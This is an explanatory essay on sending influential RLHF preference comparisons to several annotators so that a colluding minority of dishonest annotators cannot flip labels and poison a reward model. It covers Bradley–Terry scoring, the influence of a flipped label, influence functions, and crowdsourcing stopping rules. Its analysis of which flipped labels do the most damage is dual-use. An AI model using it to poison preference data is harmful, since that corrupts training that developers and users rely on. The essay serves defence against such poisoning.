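# Sending High-Influence Preference Comparisons to Several Annotators

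## Preference labels, annotators and the case for asking more than one

A language model trained only to predict text writes fluently but is not reliably helpful, truthful or safe. Developers correct this in part with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A prompt and its two responses make up one comparison.

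Most preference comparisons get a label from only one person. This keeps costs down and does limited harm as long as annotators make honest, unrelated mistakes. It works less well if a few annotators lie on purpose, and worse still if some labels affect the trained model far more than others. One proposed remedy is to send the most influential comparisons to several annotators and combine their answers.

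### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, divides the training that follows text prediction into stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on written examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Last, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In the survey's running example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred the second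 answer.

The annotator never supplies a score. What connects labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking contestants from paired contests. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of zero gives 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so labels can only determine the differences between scores.

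Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the collected labels most probable. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Because the same weights score every response, a false label on one question about medicine also changes the scores of answers to other questions with similar features. The last stage of training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores.

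In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) includes a further step in which developers aggregate the judgements of annotators who have judged the same item, for example by majority, before they fit the reward model. The number of different annotators who label the same comparison is its redundancy, which is usually one, so there is often nothing to aggregate. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes an implicit assumption in the standard pipeline that each pair needs only one annotation. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four annotations per comparison and kept one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) mentions a source dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler.

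### Choosing which comparisons to label

Labels cost money, so developers want to buy the informative ones. In active selection, software uses the current reward model to pick the comparisons whose labels should improve it most. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted-sum reward model, the information in a comparison is the product of how far apart the two responses' features are and p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that response A wins. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest, about 0.20 when p is 73%, and 0.0475 when p is 95%. If the features differ equally, a comparison whose outcome the model predicts with 95% confidence therefore carries less than a fifth of the information of an even one. Comparing two nearly identical responses yields almost no information, even if people split evenly on them.

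*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that selects which comparisons to label. For each prompt, the system generated sixteen responses and predicted the winner of every possible pair with an ensemble of 100 slightly different reward models. It then sent the pair on which the predictions varied most for one label. For a prompt asking whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative in sentiment, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched ordinary training on 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of that gain, because the system also updated both the reward model and the language model continually as labels came in. The annotators were simulated by a reward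 model fitted to real human feedback, and the simulation included random noise but no dishonest answers.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, with a pool of thirty language models writing the responses. Their software predicted each response's score with a margin of error, selected one pair per prompt, obtained a label and retrained the reward model before the next batch. With as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, the resulting datasets matched or beat those built by fixed rules, though here too the judge was an AI model rather than a person.

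Researchers disagree about which comparisons to label. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties, comparisons on which honest annotators split almost equally. They argue that a comparison with a large margin of error doesn't need a label if the whole margin lies on one side of zero, because the winner is already clear. The two selection rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced instead look for pairs in which one response is probably much better. Some active selection rules therefore send annotators more contested comparisons than others do, which matters a good deal for the defence.

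Under either approach, collecting only one label per comparison gives each annotator more influence than before, partly because the dataset is smaller. Someone who labels 500 comparisons supplies 0.25% of a dataset of 200,000 but 2.5% of a dataset of 20,000. A large random dataset also contains many overlapping comparisons, so honest labels on similar pairs can outweigh a false one. A rule that skips comparisons that earlier labels seem to have settled collects fewer of these overlapping labels, which leaves fewer to counter a false one. This second effect is an inference from how the rules work; neither experiment included annotators who lied.

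Chatbot Arena ranks language models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 2 of 57,477 human votes changed which model came first. On MT-bench, a smaller benchmark with carefully written questions and expert annotators, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. This is only a loose analogy for reward models, because swapping first and second place on a leaderboard matters less than changing what a reward model favours, and because the researchers removed votes, whereas a dishonest annotator would reverse them. For reward models, the relevant quantity is influence, meaning how much the trained model would change if the label of one comparison were flipped.

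### The threat

The adversary here is a colluding minority, fewer than half the annotators, who agree in advance on their answers. For example, they might agree to prefer whichever response speaks well of a certain company. Each colluder sees only the comparisons assigned to them, can lie only on those, and may answer honestly nearly all the time. Colluders cannot choose their assignments, alter anyone else's labels, write the candidate responses or touch the training code. Extra annotators would not protect against an outsider who tampers with the stored dataset, so that is a separate problem.

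The basic reason to send a comparison to several annotators is that a small group is less likely to decide the result. If each influential comparison goes to one randomly chosen annotator, a group that makes up 10% of the workforce decides about 10% of them. If three independently drawn annotators vote on each comparison instead, the group has a majority of the votes on about 2.8%.

The damage from false labels depends heavily on which comparisons they affect. Wu trained two small reward models, of 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on data with randomly flipped labels. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it in the larger. Flipping labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the same number on the clearest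 comparisons left it largely intact. The usual quality check, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences, did little to reveal the false labels, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% were flipped at random.

An attacker can steer training towards a chosen outcome by flipping a small, carefully selected set of preference labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) set out to defend against this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their attacker can select labels from anywhere in the dataset, whereas a colluding annotator can select only from their own assignments. The annotator is considerably weaker, so results about the stronger attacker overstate what annotators could achieve by flipping the same number of labels.

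### The argument for redundancy, in five premises

The defence is a form of adaptive redundancy in which the most influential comparisons go to the most annotators. Its advocates need to show that this removes most of a colluding minority's power and is worth the cost. Their argument rests on five premises. The extra labels protect less than they appear to if any of the first four is false. If only the fifth is false, the protection is real, but the developer should have spent the money on something else.

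1. The developer can identify influential comparisons in time. "In time" means before the label enters training, while it is still possible to ask someone else. There is some ground for optimism. Asghari and colleagues computed their measure of uncertainty before buying any label, although uncertainty about a winner is not the same thing as influence. Yang and colleagues showed that in a simplified class of language models the size of a flip's immediate effect on training depends only on the two responses, so that a developer can calculate it beforehand. The Chatbot Arena result is less encouraging. The two decisive votes there were upsets, in which a leading model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The effect of removing a vote depends on how the vote went, and influence in that sense becomes visible only after the first label has arrived.

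2. Extra annotators are independent draws from a pool in which colluders are a minority. The 2.8% above assumes exactly this. Colluders who make up a tenth of the whole workforce may still be most of the people qualified to label Portuguese legal questions, and one person may hold several accounts. Deliberate matching of annotators to comparisons can also break the premise. Liu and colleagues review methods that choose the annotator along with the comparison, according to estimated expertise. That may be a sensible use of honest experts, but it is no longer a random draw.

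3. Honest annotators lean towards the same answer. Where they split evenly, a single colluder can settle the vote, and near-ties are what some active rules seek out. Agreement can be low even without such selection: Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels of a widely used public dataset only 56% of the time, and the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. Nor is agreement always a sign of truth. Wording and page layout can push all honest annotators the same wrong way, and more votes will not remove an error that the voters share. Coyne raises a prior question, whether annotators give evidence about some fact or exercise authority, as a representative group that decides how a model should behave. On the second view an even split may simply be the result, with no correct label behind it for a vote to recover.

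4. The aggregation rule gives colluders no more than their share of weight. A plain majority gives everyone one vote. Other rules count annotators according to estimated reliability, which helps against careless work but can reward a colluder who answers honestly on everything except the agreed targets. Many statistical models of annotators invite this problem, since they describe each person's reliability with one number that holds for every prompt. Liu and colleagues criticise that assumption for ordinary reasons, because the same person may be dependable on some kinds of prompt and poor on others. Someone who lies on a single topic fits the description too.

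5. The money would not do more good elsewhere. A second label on an old comparison is a first label that some new comparison does not get. Lin, Mausam and Weld, in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, argued that classifiers often become more accurate with noisy examples labelled once, though they added that in some cases relabelling is extremely important. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, then treated relabelling and new labelling as competing purchases, found that traditional active-learning methods choose badly between them, and proposed methods that choose better. Their concern was annotators' mistakes, so the value of stopping a coordinated lie has to be added to the calculation. Active selection pushes on both sides of it: each false label does more harm, and each new honest label that the developer forgoes was worth more. Some rival defences need no extra labels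 at all. Yang and colleagues delete or down-weight the comparisons whose flips would have the most effect, which discards honest information along with any lies, and in their tests this loss could outweigh the harm from the attack when the attacker flipped fewer labels.

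## Which comparisons have high influence, and how that differs from being hard

The defence's first premise was that a developer can find the influential comparisons before their labels enter training. For the simplest kind of reward model, the developer can use a short formula to calculate a comparison's influence before anyone labels the comparison. Deep reward models need approximations, which have had mixed results.

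### What a flipped label does to the model

Suppose the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features. Let θ be the list of weights, and let x be the comparison's feature difference, meaning the features of response A minus those of response B. The Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator picks A is then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x)). Let the label y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. Fitting minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labels. One comparison's contribution to the gradient, the slope of that loss with respect to the weights, is

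gradient = (p − y)x.

A label for A contributes (p − 1)x to the loss gradient, and a label for B contributes px. The difference is x, which doesn't depend on p, so flipping the label changes the fit by the same amount whether the model gave A a 51% chance or a 99% chance.

How far the weights then move depends on how firmly the other labels hold them in place. The Hessian, written H, measures this. It is a matrix, the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all the comparisons in the dataset. To a first approximation, flipping a label from A to B changes the weights by

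Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹x,

and the size of that change is the comparison's influence.

Suppose a model has two features: politeness, which varies in almost every comparison, and whether a response recommends a drug dose, which few do. Let H be diagonal, with entries of 25 for politeness and 0.5 for doses. A comparison with a predicted probability of 50% adds 0.25 to a feature's entry if the responses differ by one unit on that feature, so 100 such comparisons would produce the politeness entry and two would produce the dose entry. Flipping the label on a one-unit difference in politeness moves the weights by 1/25, or 0.04. Flipping one on doses moves them by 1/0.5, or 2, fifty times as far. If both comparisons start at 50%, the politeness flip lowers the predicted probability of the originally preferred response to 49%, and the dose flip lowers it to 12%.

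The approximation is excellent for politeness, which has a hundred labels, but crude for doses, which has only two. Flipping one politeness label changes the split from 50–50 to 49–51, and the exact change in the fitted weight is log(51/49), or about 0.04, which matches the approximation. Flipping one of the two dose labels makes them unanimous, and the best-fitting weight then grows without bound unless the developer penalises large weights. The formula can therefore understate the damage from a flip when there are few labels, although it still ranks those comparisons highest.

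The margin matters indirectly, because it affects how much each comparison adds to H. If the model predicts every winner with 95% confidence, it takes about 526 comparisons instead of 100 for an entry of H to reach 25. So a topic where the better answer always looks obvious can remain poorly covered after hundreds of labels.

Deleting a label, unlike flipping it, takes away (p − y)x. When the model favours A at 95%, deleting a vote for A removes 0.05x and deleting an upset (a vote for B) removes 0.95x. This is why both decisive Chatbot Arena votes were upsets. Most Arena votes matter very little. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leading model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials.

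Some changes to the weights do no harm. If z is the feature difference between two responses that users might see, a flip changes their score difference by −zᵀH⁻¹x. For example, a false label on a comparison about doses doesn't change the score difference between two poems. A developer who knows which answers to protect can rank comparisons by their effect on those answers. If the developer doesn't know what colluders want, they have to use an overall measure, such as the average effect across a broad set of prompts.

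### Uncertainty and difficulty

A comparison can be uncertain because its outcome is hard to predict, with p close to 50%, or because few labels inform the estimate of its score difference. The variance of that estimate is roughly xᵀH⁻¹x, which is 2 for the dose comparison and 0.04 for the politeness one, so their margins of error (two standard deviations) are about ±2.8 and ±0.4. The same expression gives how far flipping a comparison's label shifts its own score difference, so influence is closely tied to the imprecision of the estimate. It is not necessarily connected to how uncertain the outcome is, because a model can estimate very precisely that people will split evenly.

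A comparison is hard when people disagree about which response is better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example from a public dataset of summaries. Twenty-two annotators split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. Both summaries asked whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and one also asked about the best route. On another comparison, in which both summaries concerned a relationship with a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

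Nobody has published influence figures for these two comparisons, but the formula suggests that flipping the road-trip label would change little, because the summaries have nearly the same content and their feature difference is probably small. Leaving the unanimous comparison to one person could be far riskier if few other comparisons in the dataset depend on the same features. Asking more people about the road trip mainly improves the estimate of a near-tie, and does so slowly. If 22 votes split evenly, the share of annotators who prefer the first summary could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

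Hard comparisons can still be useful for training. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models of 13 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the best at predicting preferences in a test set, ahead of the one trained on the comparisons with the most agreement. The model trained on the comparisons with the least agreement was clearly the worst. Some hard comparisons are also less evenly balanced than a first vote suggests. In the project that collected the summaries, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the most challenging comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them.

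Influence and difficulty together give four cases.

| | Easy: honest annotators agree | Hard: honest annotators split |
|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | One lie does great damage and a few honest votes can correct it. Extra annotators help most here. | One lie does great damage, but a vote may not settle the matter. Discussion, an expert or a recorded split may serve better. |
| **Low influence** | One label is enough. | One label is enough, or none. |

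Suppose one of three annotators lies by voting for the worse response. If each honest annotator has a 95% chance of picking the better response, the two of them outvote the liar 90% of the time. If that chance is 55%, they do so only 30% of the time, so colluders can change the result more easily when the responses are nearly tied.

A developer who sends every uncertain comparison to extra annotators will spend much of the money on comparisons in the right-hand column. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), a study of classification, notes that highly uncertain items tend to have noisier labels, and its method sends them to the most accurate labellers. This makes sense when the errors are honest mistakes, but it leaves the easier items, some of which may have high influence, to the less accurate labellers.

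### Signals available before any label

The simplest rule uses only the predicted outcome and selects comparisons where p(1 − p) is largest. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) built a tournament around this quantity and simulated it on 100 items with hidden scores. The tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while fitting the Bradley–Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 to do better than the tournament. But each simulated item had its own score and shared no features with the others, so every feature difference had the same length. With real responses the lengths vary, and because this rule ignores them, it would rate the road-trip comparison as highly as any in the dataset.

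Zhao and Jun combine the two kinds of uncertainty by subtracting the size of the estimated score difference from its margin of error. The result is positive only while the winner remains in doubt. In one of their worked cases, there are d comparisons, each informative only about its own weight. One is a near-tie with a small true score difference ε, and the rest have a true difference of 1. A rule that always picks the comparison with the widest margin of error needs on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every winner, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By the same rough estimate, half of the 200 labels go to the near-tie and every other comparison gets about one. This saves many labels when annotators are honest, but it is nearly the opposite of what is needed to defend against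 a colluder, because a single lie could decide any of the 99 easy comparisons.

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, comes closer to measuring influence. It selects the comparisons that most increase the determinant of the information matrix, which here is H. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x. In the two-feature example, an even comparison about doses raises the determinant by 50% and an even comparison about politeness raises it by 1%, so the method selects the dose comparison.

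Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested D-optimal selection on reward models. A deep network has no fixed list of features, so they used the outputs of its last layer before the score, and recomputed them after each round of training. They compared eight selection methods on responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from two public datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Each round began with 500 random prompts. Ten responses to each prompt gave 45 possible pairs, or 22,500 candidates in total, and each method chose between 125 and 1,000 of them. They labelled the chosen pairs with an existing reward model, then measured how well the newly trained model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

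D-optimal selection and a variant that also counts the information in earlier labels did best on both measures, and their results varied less between runs than those of most other methods. Both improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. The experiments thoroughly test which labels most improve a reward model, but the labels came from software that made no labeling errors. None were flipped to test whether wrong labels on the selected comparisons would also do the most damage.

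The D-optimal score is likely to differ somewhat from flip influence because only the score includes the factor p(1 − p). If the model already predicts the winner of a dose comparison with 95% confidence, labelling it raises the determinant by only 9.5%, but a flip would move the weights as far as it would in an even contest. A developer who uses D-optimal design to choose comparisons should therefore drop that factor when deciding which of them need extra annotators. The version of the score that ignores earlier labels is also a poor guide for this purpose, because coverage by earlier labels makes a flip harmless.

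### Signals available after the first labels

Once a label arrives, the developer can check whether it conflicts with the model's prediction. If an annotator picks a response that the model gave a 5% chance of being preferred, the annotator may have lied or made a mistake, or the model may be wrong. Any of these justifies asking another annotator. The check is weakest on topics with little data, where lies are most effective, because predictions there are often near 50% and neither answer conflicts with them much.

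Disagreement between annotators doesn't depend on the model, but measuring it requires at least two labels per comparison, and the result is ambiguous with only a few labels. Two honest annotators agree half the time on an exact tie, and one dissenting vote on an influential comparison could equally come from an honest annotator or a colluder.

Influence functions extend the earlier algebra to deep models. They estimate how a quantity f, such as the loss on a set of held-out comparisons, would respond if training gave one comparison slightly more weight:

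influence on f = −(gradient of f)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the comparison's loss).

When a label is flipped, the last term becomes the difference between the gradients under the two possible labels. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, this is the gradient of the score difference, which takes the place of x and can be computed without a label. The method could therefore in principle rank comparisons before they are labeled, but the recent experiments on preference data applied it to labels already collected, usually to find bad ones.

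*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. Min and colleagues trained reward models of 8 billion parameters on 15,000 comparisons after flipping some labels to favour longer responses (6.56% of labels) or more flattering ones (4.17%). They then ranked the labels by estimated harm to performance on a validation set chosen to be free of the bias. A randomly chosen flipped label ranked above a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other scores, including two based on the reward model's own confidence, reached about 60%. In the original dataset, with no added flips, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels ranked most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. A consistent preference for length resembles collusion in that many false labels err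 in the same direction. It is easier to catch in one respect, because Min and colleagues knew which bias they were looking for and built the validation set to expose it.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a method that trains the language model on comparisons directly, without a reward model. They ranked 5,000 comparisons by how well each one's gradient matched that of a validation set, split them into thirds, and continued training on each third. The middle third helped most. The top third led to overfitting, and the bottom third made the model favour the responses that annotators had rejected. Because the score can be negative, a low value can mean a strong push in the wrong direction, so a developer looking for dangerous comparisons should not read it as low influence. They also replaced H with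 the identity matrix to save computation. In the two-feature example, this would remove the fifty-fold difference between doses and politeness.

Whether H is worth computing in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) ranked about 8,500 summary comparisons both with and without H. The two rankings largely agreed about the most harmful examples but overlapped little more than chance would predict on the most helpful. Removing the 30% ranked most helpful cut the reward model's accuracy to about 56% when the ranking used H, and to chance when it didn't, so the examples picked without H were more important to the model. Removing the 10% ranked most harmful with H raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimated H from small batches in a small model,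 and errors in that estimate may explain some of these results.

Different estimators can also favour different kinds of comparison. According to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), annotators preferred the shorter response in 39.9% of a random sample of human preference data. The share was 57.2% among the top 10% ranked by influence functions and 80.6% among the top 10% ranked by TracIn, a related method. A developer who sent only TracIn's top 10% to extra annotators would check votes for short answers much more often than votes for long ones, which would help colluders promoting long-winded answers.

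Liu and colleagues are similarly cautious about selection by optimal design, noting that nobody has fully studied how good its local approximations are for deep reward models. The evidence so far supports using influence to sort comparisons roughly into high and low groups, but not relying on their exact order.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours to score their 5,000 comparisons exactly on a model of 1 billion parameters. Two faster scores took five minutes together, and the comparisons they selected overlapped with the exact selection by 70% to 77%, but both require the label. Min and colleagues compressed the gradients of 100,000 comparisons in about eleven hours, and then computed the influences in 92 seconds. That is fast enough for weekly batches of annotation, but not for deciding whether to add a second annotator while the first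 is still working.

### If the model is already corrupted

All these estimates except disagreement come from the reward model, which colluders may already have influenced. If their early lies make later targets look unimportant, the defence will send each of those targets to only one annotator. A corrupted model can also still seem accurate. In Wu's experiments, randomly swapping 10% of the labels barely changed accuracy but flipped about 11% of the model's preferences. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves no signal, scores rose more strongly with length than they had in the clean model.

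For a linear model with fixed features, the colluders can lower a comparison's estimated influence only to a limited extent. The feature difference x doesn't depend on labels, and H depends on them only through p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. If false labels move the predictions on some topic from 95% to 50%, the topic looks about 5.3 times better covered than it should, and its estimated influence falls to about a fifth. This could push a borderline comparison off the list, but it could not hide one with fifty times the usual influence. The same limit isn't guaranteed for deep models, because training on false labels also changes the features.

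A more basic weakness is that H counts labels regardless of who supplied them. If colluders gave the only two labels about drug doses, the topic counts as partly covered. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) describes a related problem in classification, where some selection methods treat a labelled item as representative of its neighbourhood, so a wrong label can mislead them. In preference data, a false label would then both teach the model the wrong preference and make the software less likely to ask about similar comparisons.

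One response is to recompute the ranking in every round, including comparisons that already have a label. A comparison that looked harmless in the first week can then still get a second annotator in the fifth. This is practical when the reward model is a small network on top of fixed features, and Shen and colleagues could retrain theirs on 10,000 labels in a few minutes. Recomputing is necessary even without attacks, because Zhang and colleagues found that a comparison that helps one model can harm another. Difficulty seems more stable across models. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures difficulty by the gap between two responses' implied scores, and reports that three families of models selected data of similar quality. Re-ranking by influence helps against colluders only if honest labels keep arriving on the affected topics, because repeating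 the calculation on the same false labels repeats the error.

The developer can also compute x with a language model that has never been trained on the annotators' labels, so colluders can't shape the features. Influence functions need a similar safeguard because they score each label against a validation set, and colluders who labelled that set could make their false labels look helpful. Min and colleagues still detected biased labels with a validation set of 50 examples, so the set can be small, but it must resemble the training data. When they took it from a different dataset, the 80% detection figure fell to 62%.

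The developer can still audit a random share of the comparisons that the model ranks low by sending them to several annotators. Colluders cannot control which comparisons are drawn. If they have lied on 50 low-ranked comparisons and the developer audits 5% of that group, the chance of drawing at least one of the lies is 92%. If two lies are enough for their purpose, the chance is just under 10%. Random audits can therefore expose a broad campaign that the ranking has missed, but the developer still depends on the ranking to catch a handful of very influential lies.

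## Rules for deciding how many annotators each comparison gets

A developer with even a rough influence ranking knows which comparisons most need extra annotators, but not how many each should get. Most of the theory on that question comes from research on crowdsourcing, in which requesters pay many strangers small sums to sort images or web pages. Crowdsourcing researchers have closely studied how hard items are to label, but they have mostly treated all mistakes as equally harmful, so their rules need adjusting for comparisons that differ in influence.

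### Fixed numbers, escalation and stopping

Under fixed redundancy, every comparison on a list goes to the same number of annotators. Under an escalation rule, the developer asks a few annotators and adds more only if they disagree. Under a stopping rule, the developer asks one annotator at a time and stops once confident of the answer.

Escalation can save money without changing any result. Suppose the developer asks two annotators and adds a third only if they disagree. The outcome always matches a majority vote of three, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. If 95% of honest annotators prefer the same response, two of them disagree 9.5% of the time, so the developer buys an average of about 2.1 labels per comparison instead of 3. Colluders gain nothing from the change. A group that makes up 10% of the workforce still has a 2.8% chance of deciding the result. HelpSteer2,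 a public preference dataset, was collected with a two-stage rule of this general kind.

Annotators can't disagree until a comparison has two labels, so using disagreement to assign extra labels across a whole dataset at least doubles the annotation cost. It is cheaper to use influence to choose which comparisons get a second label, and disagreement to choose which of those get a third.

The usual stopping rule collects votes until one answer leads by a set number. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) compares a fixed sample of twenty labels with flexible sampling that averages twenty, and finds that waiting for a set lead is the best flexible strategy. This rule moves labels from cases where strong evidence arrives early to cases where it arrives slowly. If 75% of honest annotators prefer response A, stopping at a lead of three takes 5.6 votes on average and gives the wrong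 answer 3.6% of the time. A fixed majority vote needs 11 labels to be as accurate.

The right lead to require before stopping depends on how difficult the comparison is, which the developer doesn't know in advance. If only 55% of annotators prefer response A, stopping once either response leads by three votes takes about nine votes on average and still picks the wrong response 35% of the time.

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, studied how much difficulty varies on a large internal platform at Microsoft. They collected 250,000 answers to 2,700 multiple-choice questions, with at least 50 answers to each, and measured the gap between the shares of the two most popular answers. The gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range, so no single lead would have suited most questions. They proposed stopping after t votes if

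lead ≥ C√t − εt.

The required lead grows with √t because the lead in a tied contest drifts by chance at about that rate. Raising C reduces errors but costs more. The term εt lowers the required lead as votes accumulate, so that the rule also stops on near-ties. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, ignoring rounding, three unanimous votes are enough to stop. The required lead peaks at five after 25 votes and falls to zero by 100, so the questioning always ends.

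If ε is zero, the expected number of votes grows as one over the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 needs about 25 times as many votes as a gap of 0.5. Setting ε to 0.2 cuts that ratio to about five. In simulations, values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best trade-off between errors and number of votes over the whole set of questions, so accepting more mistakes on the closest questions was worthwhile. On a public set of 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the rule needed about 6 answers per question to match the error rate from using all 10 available. A simulation in *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) reached an error rate under 5% with fewer than 8 workers per question on average.

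A developer can also consider the price of each label when deciding whether to collect another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, minimise the chance of a wrong answer plus a fixed price per label, with a cap on the number of labels. The best rule under these conditions is to stop when the evidence for one answer crosses a boundary. The boundaries for the two answers move closer together as the cap approaches, because fewer labels remain that could change the result. With a cap of 10 labels, their method used 9.3 on average and was right 92.6% of the time. With a cap of 20, it used 14.5 and was right 97.7% of the time.

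Li and colleagues' full method also chooses which worker to ask next, based on estimated accuracy. A developer worried about collusion would do better to omit this step and keep drawing annotators at random.

### When every task is equally hard

In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) found that, in the worst case, using the answers so far to choose the next worker's tasks reduces the requester's cost by no more than a constant factor.

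In their model, each worker has a fixed chance a of answering correctly, which is the same on every task. The quality of the crowd, σ², is the average of (2a − 1)² over workers. A worker who is always right contributes 1 to that average and a worker who guesses contributes 0. To keep the average error rate below ε, a requester needs a number of labels per task proportional to

(1/σ²) · log(1/ε).

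A random assignment fixed in advance achieves this proportionality if the requester combines the answers well. Karger and colleagues proved that no adaptive scheme can improve on it for every crowd of the same quality.

Shifting labels between tasks doesn't help much. Suppose 30% of workers are always right, the rest toss a coin, and the requester knows which are which. The requester has to guess only when every label on a task came from a coin-tosser, so the error rate with r labels is ½ × 0.7ʳ. That is 1.4% with 10 labels and 0.04% with 20. Each additional label removes less error than the one before, so if all tasks start out alike, giving one task 15 labels and another 5 produces more errors than giving each 10.

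Adaptive assignment does help with some crowds. Karger and colleagues give an example in which some workers are perfect and the rest answer at random. The requester splits 10,000 tasks into groups of 100 and sends each group to one worker after another until two give identical answers to all 100 tasks. Two workers answering at random would almost never match, so the method makes very few errors when the budget exceeds 2/σ² labels per task, or about 7 if 30% of workers are perfect. It fails when no worker is perfect. It would also fail against collusion, because two workers who had agreed on all 100 answers beforehand would match, and the requester would accept their answers.

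An adaptive rule can also be worth using when it improves efficiency only by a constant factor. In *On the efficiency of data collection for crowdsourced classification*, Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings compared giving every task the same number of labels with always sending the next label to the task whose answer is least certain. In simulations with equally hard tasks, the adaptive rule was about 1.9 times as efficient when the requester knew each worker's accuracy, and 1.3 times when the requester had to estimate it. Their theoretical guarantees had suggested a factor of at least four, but the guarantee for equal allocation was too pessimistic.

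Karger and colleagues also assume that workers come and go, so the requester can't find the good ones and use them again. They conclude that adaptive methods need a reliable reputation system to reach their full potential. Many developers know their annotators and employ them for months, which removes this obstacle. However, colluders who lie only on the comparisons they target can still earn a good reputation.

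### When some tasks are harder

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, dropped the assumption of equal difficulty and found a much larger benefit. They let q be the chance that a perfect worker gives a task the positive label. For a comparison, this is the chance that a careful, honest annotator prefers response A. They then define

λ = (2q − 1)².

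A λ of 1 means that all such annotators agree, and a λ of 0 means an exact tie, so a lower λ means a harder task. λ is 0.81 if 95% prefer the same response, 0.25 if 75% do, and 0.01 if 55% do. With two possible answers, λ is the square of the gap that Abraham and colleagues measured. Workers may also misreport what they perceive, so the chance that a worker labels a task positive is qa + (1 − q)(1 − a), where a is the chance that the worker reports faithfully.

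A task needs a number of labels proportional to 1/(λσ²). A near-tie at 55% therefore needs about 81 times as many as a comparison at 95%. If the requester knew every task's difficulty, the allocation would be simple. Khetan and Oh assume instead that the requester knows roughly how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty, but not which ones they are. Their algorithm discovers this as it goes:

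1. In the opening round, every task gets a few labels from randomly assigned workers, enough to settle the easiest group.
2. The software estimates each worker's reliability from how often they agree with others, and computes a weighted vote for each task. The sign of the total gives the label and its size gives the confidence.
3. Tasks whose confidence passes a threshold get a permanent label and receive no more votes. The software repeats the round on the others if too many of the easy tasks remain.
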